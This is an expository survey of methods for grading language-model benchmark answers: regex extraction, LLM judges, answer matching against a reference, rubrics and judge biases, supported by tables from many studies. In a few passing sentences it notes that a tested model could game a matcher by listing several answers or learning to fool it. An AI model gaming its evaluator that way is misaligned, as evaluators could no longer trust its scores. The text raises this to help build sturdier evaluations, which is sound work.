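The added phrase always produces a letter, even if the reasoning supports none of the options. In one example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was asked how the windscreen wiper helped people. It concluded that drivers spent less time stopping and starting, which was not an option. After the added phrase, it wrote "B", the option about keeping people from driving too fast. As a safeguard, Belitsky and colleagues discarded results if the forced choices raised accuracy significantly.

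### Regular expressions against large judges

Large judges did far better in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a language model for 35 languages. Its developers compared regular expressions and LLM judges with human marking on three models' responses to MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with numerical answers. The prompts asked for the answer in the form "the answer is X", which should be easy for a program to find. A human annotator marked 100 responses per model on each test, 1,200 in total.

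The regular expressions came from another project, Apertus. The developers averaged the verdicts of three judges, Nemotron-49B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. Each judge saw the question, the response and the correct answer, and decided whether the last two were equivalent. This is technically answer matching, but the judges still had to work out which letter each response had chosen, because the multiple-choice tests called for a letter.

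The correlations in the table are 1 when two sets of verdicts match completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Test | Model | Correlation with human: rules | Correlation with human: judges | Accuracy: rules | Accuracy: judges | Accuracy: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.806 | 0.994 | 84% | 88.7% | 89% |
| MMLU | Qwen3 32B | 0.815 | 0.979 | 79% | 84% | 85% |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
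| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 | 0.998 | 56% | 66.3% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 32B | 0.730 | 0.989 | 59% | 73.7% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.987 | 59% | 61% | 59% |
| GPQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.851 | 0.987 | 42% | 49.3% | 50% |
| GPQA | Qwen3 32B | 0.848 | 0.967 | 54% | 64% | 62% |
| GPQA | Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 46% | 46.3% | 46% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.340 | 0.993 | 57% | 92.3% | 92% |
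| GSM8K | Qwen3 32B | 0.400 | 1.000 | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.586 | 1.000 | 82% | 93% | 93% |

A correlation does not usually show the direction of the errors, but these figures do. Let *r* be the accuracy according to the rules and *h* the accuracy according to the annotator. If the rules accept only responses that the annotator also accepts, the correlation must be

√( *r*(1 − *h*) / (*h*(1 − *r*)) )

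For Llama on MMLU, this gives √(0.84 × 0.11 / (0.89 × 0.16)) = 0.806, the reported value. The formula reproduces all 12 correlations, so the rules never accepted a response that the annotator rejected. All 128 of their errors were rejections of correct responses. The rules rejected 8% of the correct responses on the multiple-choice tests and 28% on GSM8K.

The developers attribute these errors to formatting such as bold, italics and boxed answers, which varied from model to model. Gemma kept closely to the requested format, and the rules marked its answers without error on all three multiple-choice tests. As a result, the rules scored Qwen and Gemma level on MMLU-Pro, although the annotator put Qwen 14 points ahead. On GSM8K, the rules exaggerated the differences between models, giving scores of 57% to 82% where the annotator gave 90% to 93%.

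The judges' accuracy figures were always within two points of the annotator's. For Gemma on MMLU-Pro, the judges' figure was two points higher. The published figures are consistent with only one of the three judges wrongly accepting each of six responses, in which case a majority vote would have removed those errors.

The comparison somewhat understates how well rules can work, because the developers did not adapt them to each model. They acknowledge that better patterns are possible but consider writing them too tedious. They also did not test a small judge, so the results don't show whether one would have been good enough.

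Better models probably explain only part of the change since 2024. About 40% of Khatun and Brown's sample contained no answer that their script could find, while the EuroLLM developers used larger models and a prompt that asked for a standard answer phrase. The EuroLLM developers also gave their judges the correct answer, so the judges didn't have to solve the question. Khatun and Brown wrote their own script, while the EuroLLM developers borrowed theirs.

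### Showing the judge a wrong answer as well

A judge can also be given an incorrect answer alongside the correct one. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used this design for questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The models answered in their own words, without options. GPT-4o then marked each response correct or incorrect, using the question, the correct answer and one incorrect answer.

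The judge can compare the response with the wrong answer as well as the key, much as a ranker does with A-VERT's wrong texts. Given the Moon question's key and "The Earth's shadow", it could check which of the two the response supports. But a single wrong answer can't represent every possible mistake, and a response may match neither text.

The lenient prompt instructed the judge to accept a response if any part of it agreed with the correct answer, and to reject it only if it clearly agreed with the incorrect answer or directly contradicted the correct one. These rules conflict when a response endorses both answers, and they don't cover an evasive response that supports neither.

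Two of the researchers marked 235 responses by the same criteria. The judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% of responses (Cohen's κ = 0.81) and with the other on 86.0% (κ = 0.73). The two researchers agreed with each other on 95.7% (κ = 0.92). The paper's average κ of 0.82 includes the agreement between the two researchers. Without it, the average between the judge and a researcher is 0.77.

The judge agreed well with the researchers, but clearly less than they agreed with each other. The study did not test the same judge without the incorrect answer, so it can't show how much that answer helped.

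### Rules first, then a model

Evaluators can combine the two methods by using rules for the easy responses and a model for the rest. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing what models know about English and Kiswahili for teaching children to read. The prompt asked for a single letter, and six regular expressions looked for it in the response. If none matched, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the response instead. In each language, about 90% of the more than 100 models tested never gave a response that required the judge.

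The fallback judge was given the correct letter and returned true or false for whether the response indicated it. Refusals and wrong letters therefore both come back as false. A prompt that returned the chosen letter, or Z when there was none, would have distinguished them. The fallback also can't correct a rule that extracts the wrong letter, because the program only sends it responses from which the rules extracted no letter.

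When neither the rules nor the fallback judge could identify the chosen option, Lelièvre and colleagues excluded the response from the score and reported the number of exclusions. They also recorded which method graded each response, so readers can separate the rule-based scores from the judge's.

### Dropping unreadable responses or counting them as wrong

The study's figures show how much the treatment of unreadable responses affects scores. The English test has 137 questions, including short-answer questions that LLM judges graded separately. The table gives three possible scores for each model. The middle score, calculated for comparison, counts unreadable responses as wrong, which the study did not do.

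| Model | Responses the rules could not read | Score if dropped | Score if counted as wrong | Score with the fallback judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 | 127/131 = 96.9% | 127/137 = 92.7% | 133/137 = 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 | 95/103 = 92.2% | 95/137 = 69.3% | 129/137 = 94.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40 | 52/97 = 53.6% | 52/137 = 38.0% | 67/137 = 48.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 23 points below Kimi K2.5 when unreadable responses count as wrong, but only 3 points below with the fallback judge. Most of the 23-point gap is therefore due to formatting rather than knowledge.

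Dropping the responses works well for those two models but flatters Qwen3-1.7B by almost 5 points. The fallback judge accepted only 15 of its 40 unreadable responses, or 38%, compared with 54% of the others. The two groups combine as follows:

score on all questions = (1 − *u*) × accuracy on readable responses + *u* × accuracy on unreadable responses

Here *u* is the unreadable share. For Qwen3-1.7B, *u* = 40/137 = 0.29, and the formula gives 0.71 × 53.6% + 0.29 × 37.5% = 48.9%.

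These calculations assume that the fallback judge was right. It accepted all 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's unreadable responses, a higher rate than for the rest of that model's answers. The readable group may have scored lower because it includes short-answer questions, which could be harder. But the fallback judge may also have been lenient, since it saw the correct letter and came from the same company as the model. Lelièvre and colleagues compared three judges on the short-answer grading and found no meaningful favouritism, but that check did not cover the fallback.

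Dropping responses can also distort a comparison between two versions of one model. Ibrahim and colleagues removed refusals from most of their tests by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". On the medical questions, the search removed 633 of 14,000 responses from the original Llama 70B but only 50 from the version trained to be warm. Counting those refusals as wrong would have reduced the original model's advantage by up to about four points.

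How to score a badly formatted answer depends on what the test is for. If another program has to read the model's output, bad formatting is a failure. For a test of knowledge, *EuroLLM-22B* argues that small formatting differences should not affect the score and belong in separate tests of instruction-following. A refusal, however, gives no answer, so a measure of how many questions the model answers correctly should count it as a miss.

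When nobody can check the unreadable responses, an evaluator can report a range, as for the questionnaire scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, the range would run from 38.0% (52/137) if all 40 unreadable responses were wrong to 67.2% (92/137) if all were right.

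## Language models that compare an answer with the reference

An option extractor works best when the model being tested has seen the options, because otherwise the model's response may fit none of them. Answer matching avoids this problem by comparing the response only with the reference answer. The main evidence for answer matching comes from Chandak and colleagues.

### What the matcher has to decide

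A reference-free judge is given only the question and the response, so it has to recall or work out the answer itself. An answer matcher is also given the key and can rely on that instead. For the Moon response, reference-free judging requires some knowledge of astronomy, while a matcher only has to recognise that "we see more or less of the sunlit side" paraphrases the key.

Chandak and colleagues prompt the matcher to accept a response that contains at least as much information as the key. The response may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the key "dog", and it may add other correct answers. Numbers must be within 1% of the key. They also instruct the matcher not to assess whether the response is correct, which conflicts with the rule about added answers, because checking that an addition is correct requires assessing it. A model could exploit this by listing several answers, one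 of which might match. They mention this risk but did not test it.

Matching can also be harder than judging. Suppose a question asks for any network that contains a loop. A judge can check the response for a loop, but a matcher has to compare it with a reference that is only one of many correct networks. Translation, summarisation and programming tasks have the same problem.

### What the options give away

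The argument for withholding the options rests on the Qwen3-4B classifier described earlier, which chose among the options without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 83% on TruthfulQA v2, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, where guessing gives 50%. If it guessed at random whenever the options held no clue it could use, about 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 66% of the TruthfulQA v2 questions must have had such a clue.

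Some clues are easy to see. In one biology question, the key lists six parts of a cell and is much longer than the other nine options. In the entropy question described earlier, the key, "0", is the only option without a unit. Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the classifier scored 61%, compared with 39% on MMLU itself.

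These figures show how much information the options contain, but not how much that information contributes to published scores. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options, and a model that can also read the question may not use the clues at all.

### Agreement on maths problems

Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems. The table shows each method's agreement with the program as Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement.

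| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as reference-free judge | 0.72 |
| True/false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text | 0.07 |

The two DeepSeek V3 results are the cleanest comparison because the same model graded the same responses with and without the reference answer. Access to the reference mattered more than model size, since a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a reference-free judge with 671 billion.

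In the last three rows, Qwen2.5-7B answers the questions again in a different format, and π shows whether it gets the same ones right, so a low value doesn't mean that a grader misread a response. In the true/false version, the model has to accept the key and reject every distractor. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but at those rates a π of 0.43 means that the true/false verdicts and the program disagree on about 28% of the questions. Repeating the free-response test would show how much of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs.

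In 85% of the cases where standard multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model chose the right option but had not produced the right answer on its own.

### Agreement with human graders

No program can check most answers written in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues also graded responses by hand. The responses came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, which answered questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. Two of the researchers compared the responses with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. The analysis covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders thought could be answered without the options and had only one correct answer.

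On both tests, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Reference-free judges agreed less with the humans, and multiple choice agreed even less. In over 80% of their errors, two strong judges, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini, accepted responses that the humans had rejected.

However, the human annotators followed nearly the same rules as the matcher. A response had to cover everything in the key, and a number had to be within 1% of the key's value. High agreement therefore shows that language models can make this comparison as people do, but not that the comparison always identifies correct answers.

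The reference-free judges instead had to decide whether the response was true. If the key was wrong or left out a valid alternative, correctly accepting a response would count as a false acceptance. Keeping only questions with one correct answer reduces this problem but can't remove it. The annotators had little choice but to grade against the key, because the questions cover more fields than two people could master. The problem affects the MATH result less, since the answers there are mostly numbers or formulas with few valid alternatives.

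### Questions that need their options

The filtering also limits how far the result applies. DeepSeek V3 first rated how well each of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions could stand alone, and about 5,500 passed. The annotators then rejected 307 of the 800 they sampled from these. At these rates, only about 28% of MMLU-Pro would pass both steps. This estimate is rough because the sample was balanced by subject and the first cut-off was deliberately strict.

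Some questions make no sense without options, such as "Which of the following options is correct?" Others make sense but have too many acceptable answers. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) gives examples from QBench-Video, a test of video quality. One question asks which kind of distortion does not exist in a video. The reference answer is "underexposure", but without the options any other absent distortion would be just as correct. Another asks how clear the details of a crowd are, and only the options show that "poor" and "very poor" are different answers.

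The filtering removed many questions from law, history and psychology, but fewer from subjects with numerical answers. Answers to the remaining questions are probably easier to match, since comparing two numbers takes less judgment than comparing two explanations of a legal rule.

Chandak and colleagues suggest rewriting unsuitable questions or giving several reference answers. They also argue that evaluators who only want to rank models can keep the unsuitable questions, because these act as random noise. Their own results give some reason for caution, since Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking on the full set of questions but not on the filtered set.

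### Rankings, costs and reliability

Switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the rankings even on the filtered questions. Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Several smaller commercial models rose, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, perhaps because their developers train them mainly for conversation. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best model reached about 60%. These changes reflect both the hidden options and the new grader, but the grader's close agreement with human graders suggests that most of the change comes from hiding the options.

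Answer matching adds a second model, but it doesn't necessarily cost more than multiple choice. Across 17 models, the total cost was no higher with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher, and it was lower with Llama 4 Scout. The tested models wrote longer responses when they saw options. They usually solved the problem first, and if their result was not listed, they tried again or went through the options one by one. The saving therefore depends on how the tested models behave and what the matcher costs.

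Chandak and colleagues also answer the objection that LLM graders are unreliable. Evaluators can make the test repeatable by using a fixed open model as the matcher and turning off random sampling. When DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B each graded the same responses, none of the differences in ranking were statistically significant. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores to guard against models that learn to fool the matcher. A model that does well only under answer matching would then be suspect.

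### How capable the matcher has to be

Small matchers do not always come close to human agreement. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested three judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a given device type. A program calculated the keys from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so nobody had to decide what was true. Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. When the judges received the key, they also received the permitted margin of error.

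| Judge | Key shown | Cohen's κ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

With the answer key, both small models had lower balanced errors (13% and 12%) than Claude Opus 5.5 had without it (21%). This supports Chandak and colleagues' main claim, but the small models were much worse than Opus was with the key. Because most of the answers were wrong, Qwen3-8B's false acceptances raised the apparent accuracy from 20.4% to 32.5%.

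The comparison was harder here than on MATH because the answers were two to five sentences long and the rules varied by question. A looked-up value had to be within 1% of the key and a median within 5%, while a count had to match exactly. The Qwen judges also ran in a compressed form, which may have reduced their accuracy.

Without the answer key, both Qwen judges ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time, yet Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the system's wrong answers. Opus ranked the systems better but accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the one system that could query the database, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched papers. Showing Opus the passages that each system had retrieved raised κ only slightly, to 0.576; eight passages are too few to confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers.

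Opus's results also show that reference-free judges are not always lenient. Without the key, it rejected correct answers at nearly three times the rate at which it accepted wrong ones. False acceptances still made up nearly 60% of its errors, because there were about four times as many wrong answers as correct ones. Chandak and colleagues' 80% is also a share of errors, so it too depends partly on how many responses were wrong.

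In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), another large comparison of matchers, 54 language models compared 1,994 responses with reference answers and could award partial credit. Three people marked each response in the same way, and the average κ between them was 0.801. Half of the models reached the study's top tier, which required agreeing with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or better. Model size did not reliably predict agreement. Gemma 3 27B had a κ of 0.812, while Llama 3.1 405B had 0.790. An evaluator should therefore test a particular matcher on a sample of responses instead of assuming that any recent or large model is good enough.

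### Rubrics and official answers

Exam boards often publish a rubric, a list of criteria with the marks for each. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested whether a rubric makes the grader's ability unimportant, using 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered every question. They then graded all the answers three times, along with an empty answer sheet and the official answers, for a total of 3,456 grades.

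Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised Luna's own exam score by up to 0.143 of full marks but changed the average grade it gave by 0.001. More expensive models gave almost the same grades as cheaper ones.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The table shows the intraclass correlation, the share of score variation that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

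| What the judge saw | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no real difference, but removing the official answer as well reduced agreement and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. The judges could still separate good answers from bad on a maths question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores fell to about a third of its previous size. Despite the paper's title, the judges relied mainly on the official answer, as they do in answer matching.

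Luna and Sonnet 5 are cheaper than their makers' best models but much more capable than the compressed Qwen3-8B in the solar-cell study, and Lin leaves open how weak a model can be before the result no longer holds. No person marked the answers. The judges gave the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers nearly full marks, which rules out large errors but not shared mistakes on partly correct answers. On essays, the judges gave all six sets of answers almost the same marks, with or without a rubric.

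### Position bias

LLM judges have several known biases, but most of the early evidence comes from judges that compare two responses and pick the better one. These judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A matcher compares only one response with the reference, so this form of position bias can't affect it.

A judge may still give a different verdict depending on whether the response or the reference answer comes first. *Judge's Verdict* therefore runs two prompts with the texts in different orders and averages the scores.

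The order of the possible verdicts can also affect the judgment. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges tend to prefer scores at certain positions in the list of permitted scores, even when they grade one response at a time. A matcher that chooses between "0: no match" and "1: match" could have the same bias. The study found that a few random reorderings reduced the resulting error for most models. To check a matcher for this bias, an evaluator can rerun a sample with the order of the two verdicts swapped and count how many judgments change.

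### Length bias

Judges that compare responses also tend to prefer longer ones. A matcher has less reason to, because it only checks whether a response contains the key's meaning. Lin found little sign of length bias when the judges had a rubric. Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, but the average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Within a single question, longer answers did tend to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin argues that this is because an answer covering more of the criteria is both longer and better. This is plausible, but comparing two model families can't rule out a small bias.

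Length can still make matching harder. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) had six models answer 150 news questions in their own words and three LLM judges grade the answers for equivalent meaning. The judges disagreed most over heavily paraphrased answers and over those that surrounded the main point with a long explanation. Long responses are also more likely to contain several candidate answers, and a matcher may accept such a response if its rules allow extra information. Chandak and colleagues reduced both problems by telling models to put the final answer between tags and grading only that part.

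### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses or those of models in its family. It can affect yes/no verdicts as well as comparisons. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured it with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

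On an instruction-following test, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. On programming problems, most judges' ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. Yet 97% of GPT-5's programming verdicts were correct, so a large ratio can come from a small number of errors. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining judges from several families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

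One likely cause of self-preference is that a model believes the same wrong answer when judging as it did when writing. A reference answer should help, because the matcher no longer has to rely on its own beliefs. The available results fit this explanation. Chandak and colleagues saw no self-preference among their three matchers. In Lin's study, Luna judges scored their own family's answers 0.012 lower than Sonnet's, while Sonnet judges scored their own family's answers 0.003 higher than Luna's.

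A judge that sees a reference answer may still favor its own answers if the prompt tells it not to grade by the reference. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, collected answers from five models to 3,800 medical questions and had doctors and nine LLM judges mark them. The judges saw a sample answer, but only for orientation. Four of the five models rated their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 points higher than judges from other families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own 4.4 points lower.

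Those figures may overstate self-preference. Philipp and colleagues compared each model's marks for its own answers with other judges' marks for the same answers, so a model that gives every answer high marks would also appear to favour its own. Pombal and colleagues' ratio avoids this by comparing how the same judge marks its own failures and other models' failures. The clearest test of whether a key removes self-preference would apply that ratio to the same responses with and without the key. Until someone runs that test, choosing a matcher from a different family than the tested models is a simple precaution.

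### Open answers against options on video questions

The study by Piercy and colleagues shows how much scores can depend on the way an evaluator uses the key and options. It covers six multiple-choice tests about videos and four ways of answering them: Gemini 3.6 Flash watching the video directly, and three agents that search the video step by step. Piercy and colleagues scored each in several ways:

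- Multiple choice: the model sees the options from the start.
- Open answer with a judge: the model answers without options, and an LLM judge rates the answer from 0 to 100 against the key's text. A rating of at least 80 counts as correct.
- Open answer matched to an option: another language model picks the option closest in meaning to the open answer, or "none", which counts as wrong.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash, in per cent. The two judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

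| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer, Claude judge | Open answer, GPT judge | Matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

EgoSchema most clearly shows the difference between finding the closest option and checking whether an answer is correct. Its questions often ask for a summary of a whole video, and its options are full sentences. An open answer can easily be closer to the key than to any of the four distractors and still leave out some of what the key says. The same answers therefore scored 73.9% when matched to an option and 22.6% with the Claude judge. Neither figure is simply the model's true accuracy, because matching gives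 credit for vague answers and the judge penalises the model for leaving out details that the question may not have asked for.

With the cut-off at 80, multiple choice scored 29.1 points higher than open answers, averaged over all the tests, methods and judges. The gap would have been 13.0 points with a cut-off of 50 and 42.2 with a cut-off of 90. The choice of judge moved scores by up to 11.9 points on the same answers, and neither judge was consistently stricter. For Gemini, the Claude judge gave higher scores on five tests and a lower one on EgoSchema. A yes/no matcher has no visible cut-off, but its prompt must specify how complete an answer has to be, and changing that wording could plausibly have similar effects.

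Part of the multiple-choice advantage comes from clues in the questions and options. Gemini scored 47.6% on EgoSchema without seeing any video, compared with 20% for guessing. One question asks for two materials that a person used to stir paint, and only one option lists two. Across the six tests, Gemini kept about half of its multiple-choice accuracy without the video.

Errors in the answer keys also affect the scores. When 34 annotators rechecked the LVBench questions, the correct answer changed for 313 of the 1,530 answerable ones. Some questions had the same text for two options, such as "RACE TO RESCUE" for both A and D, with only D counted as correct. Multiple-choice scoring marks A wrong, but a matcher that compares the text would accept it.

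Piercy and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the three agents searched the video without the options and saw them only when giving their final answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and test, the score was within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score, so the options helped mainly with the final choice rather than the search. In 17 of the 18, the score was also higher than when another model matched the agent's open answer to an option.

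On LVBench, for example, one agent scored 79.2% when it chose the option itself and 67.8% when another model matched its answer to an option. The matcher returned "none" for 10.0% of the answers. Guessing among the four options for these would have added only about 2.5 points, so most of the difference has another cause. The agent had its notes on the video when it chose, while the matcher had only a short written answer. Late disclosure is therefore a practical way to reuse a multiple-choice test without a matcher, although the agent can still use clues in the options when it chooses.

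## Token F1, cosine similarity and LLM judges on the same answers

Several of the studies above compare two of the three methods, but each used different responses, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) tested all three methods on the same responses and checked them against human labels.

They took 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 200 questions from AmbigQA, half of which have more than one reasonable reading. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B each answered every question, which gave 1,200 responses in 12 sets of 100. One researcher labelled every response, and another relabelled two of the sets. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.88 on one set and 0.75 on the other. A response counted as correct if it contained at least one of the reference answers, even if it made extra claims,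 unless those claims were nonsensical. Refusals counted as wrong.

The graders were:

- exact match, which ignores only capital letters and surrounding spaces
- token F1
- BLEU, a translation measure that counts shared runs of words
- ROUGE-L, which resembles token F1 but counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts
- cosine similarity between embeddings from MiniLM, a small embedding model
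- BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens
- two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which saw the question, the reference answers and the response

Exact match and the judges return a verdict directly. The other five return a score, so they need a threshold.

### Estimating each grader's errors

With only 100 responses per set, counting errors gives a rough estimate, and some of the human labels may be wrong. Ilia and Aziz accounted for both problems with a Bayesian model that treats each response as having an unknown probability of being correct. One human label of "correct" puts this probability at about 0.75 on average, and two matching labels put it at about 0.83.

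Each grader has an unknown sensitivity, the chance that it accepts a correct response (one minus its strict error), and an unknown specificity, the chance that it rejects a wrong one (one minus its lenient error). Lee and colleagues' formula for measured accuracy gives the chance that a grader accepts a particular response when the model's true accuracy is replaced with the response's probability of being correct.

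If a response has a 0.75 probability of being correct, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 accepts it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The model starts with all values of sensitivity and specificity equally plausible, then gives more weight to those that fit the grader's verdicts. This gives a range of plausible values for each rate, which narrows as people label more responses.

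Ilia and Aziz summarise the two rates as grader F1, which counts verdicts where token F1 counts words:

grader F1 = 2 × correct responses accepted / (2 × correct responses accepted + wrong responses accepted + correct responses rejected)

The invented grader in the first section accepted 55 of 60 correct responses and 15 of 40 wrong ones, so its grader F1 is 110/130 = 0.85. Token F1 with a threshold is a grader, so it also has a grader F1.

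They call a grader good if its grader F1 is above 0.7, medium from 0.3 to 0.7, and bad below 0.3. These labels favour lenient graders when the tested model is accurate. A grader that accepts every answer scores 0.75 on a model that is right 60% of the time, and counts as good for any model that is right more than about 54% of the time.

### Which graders agreed with people

On Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA responses, the good graders included the LLM judges and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1. ROUGE-L at 0.3 and token F1 at 0.2 were medium, while exact match and BLEU at 0.6 were bad. The order changed between the 12 sets, but the LLM judges generally scored high, and so did the embedding-based graders, though only with a suitable threshold. One judge graded its own responses here, although the reference answers should limit any self-preference.

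Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, made a similar comparison and reported exact figures. Qwen2.5 7B answered 150 questions each from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (obscure facts with short answers) and NQ-Open (real search queries). The model was instructed to reply in one brief but complete sentence. Four people judged whether each response meant the same as the reference answer. The table shows Cohen's κ, averaged over the four annotators.

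| Grader | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | All 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5 72B) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
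| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Token F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LLM judge and AlignScore both agreed with the annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another. AlignScore is a small RoBERTa model trained to check whether two texts are factually consistent, which suggests that a model doesn't have to be large to match answers well.

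Cosine similarity's agreement fell from moderate to none when the threshold rose from 0.4 to 0.9. At 0.9, it gave almost every response the same verdict, and κ excludes the agreement that such uniform verdicts would produce by chance. The 0.9 threshold and the 0.3 threshold for token F1 both came from earlier published evaluations.

ROUGE-L recall did far better than token F1, although it also only counts words. With a threshold of 1, a response passes if it contains all the reference's words in the right order, however many other words it includes. Santilli and colleagues point out that a model can therefore pass by listing several answers.

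ROUGE-L F1 at 0.1 looks much weaker here than in Ilia and Aziz's results. The two sets of results use different responses and different statistics. κ falls when a grader accepts too many answers, while grader F1 may barely change.

### Why a threshold fails on another model's responses

Suppose the reference answer is "Treaty of Versailles". One model replies with only the name of a treaty. Another writes "In June 1919, after months of talks, Germany's delegates signed the Treaty of Versailles near Paris". Each model sometimes gives the wrong treaty, the Treaty of Trianon, instead. After the usual clean-up, token F1 gives these scores:

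| | Name only | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (Versailles) | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Wrong (Trianon) | 0.67 | 0.22 |

No single threshold works for both models, because the short wrong answer scores twice as high as the long correct one. A threshold of 0.8 grades the first model's answers correctly but rejects all of the second model's. Lowering it to 0.3 corrects the second model's grades but accepts both of the first model's answers.

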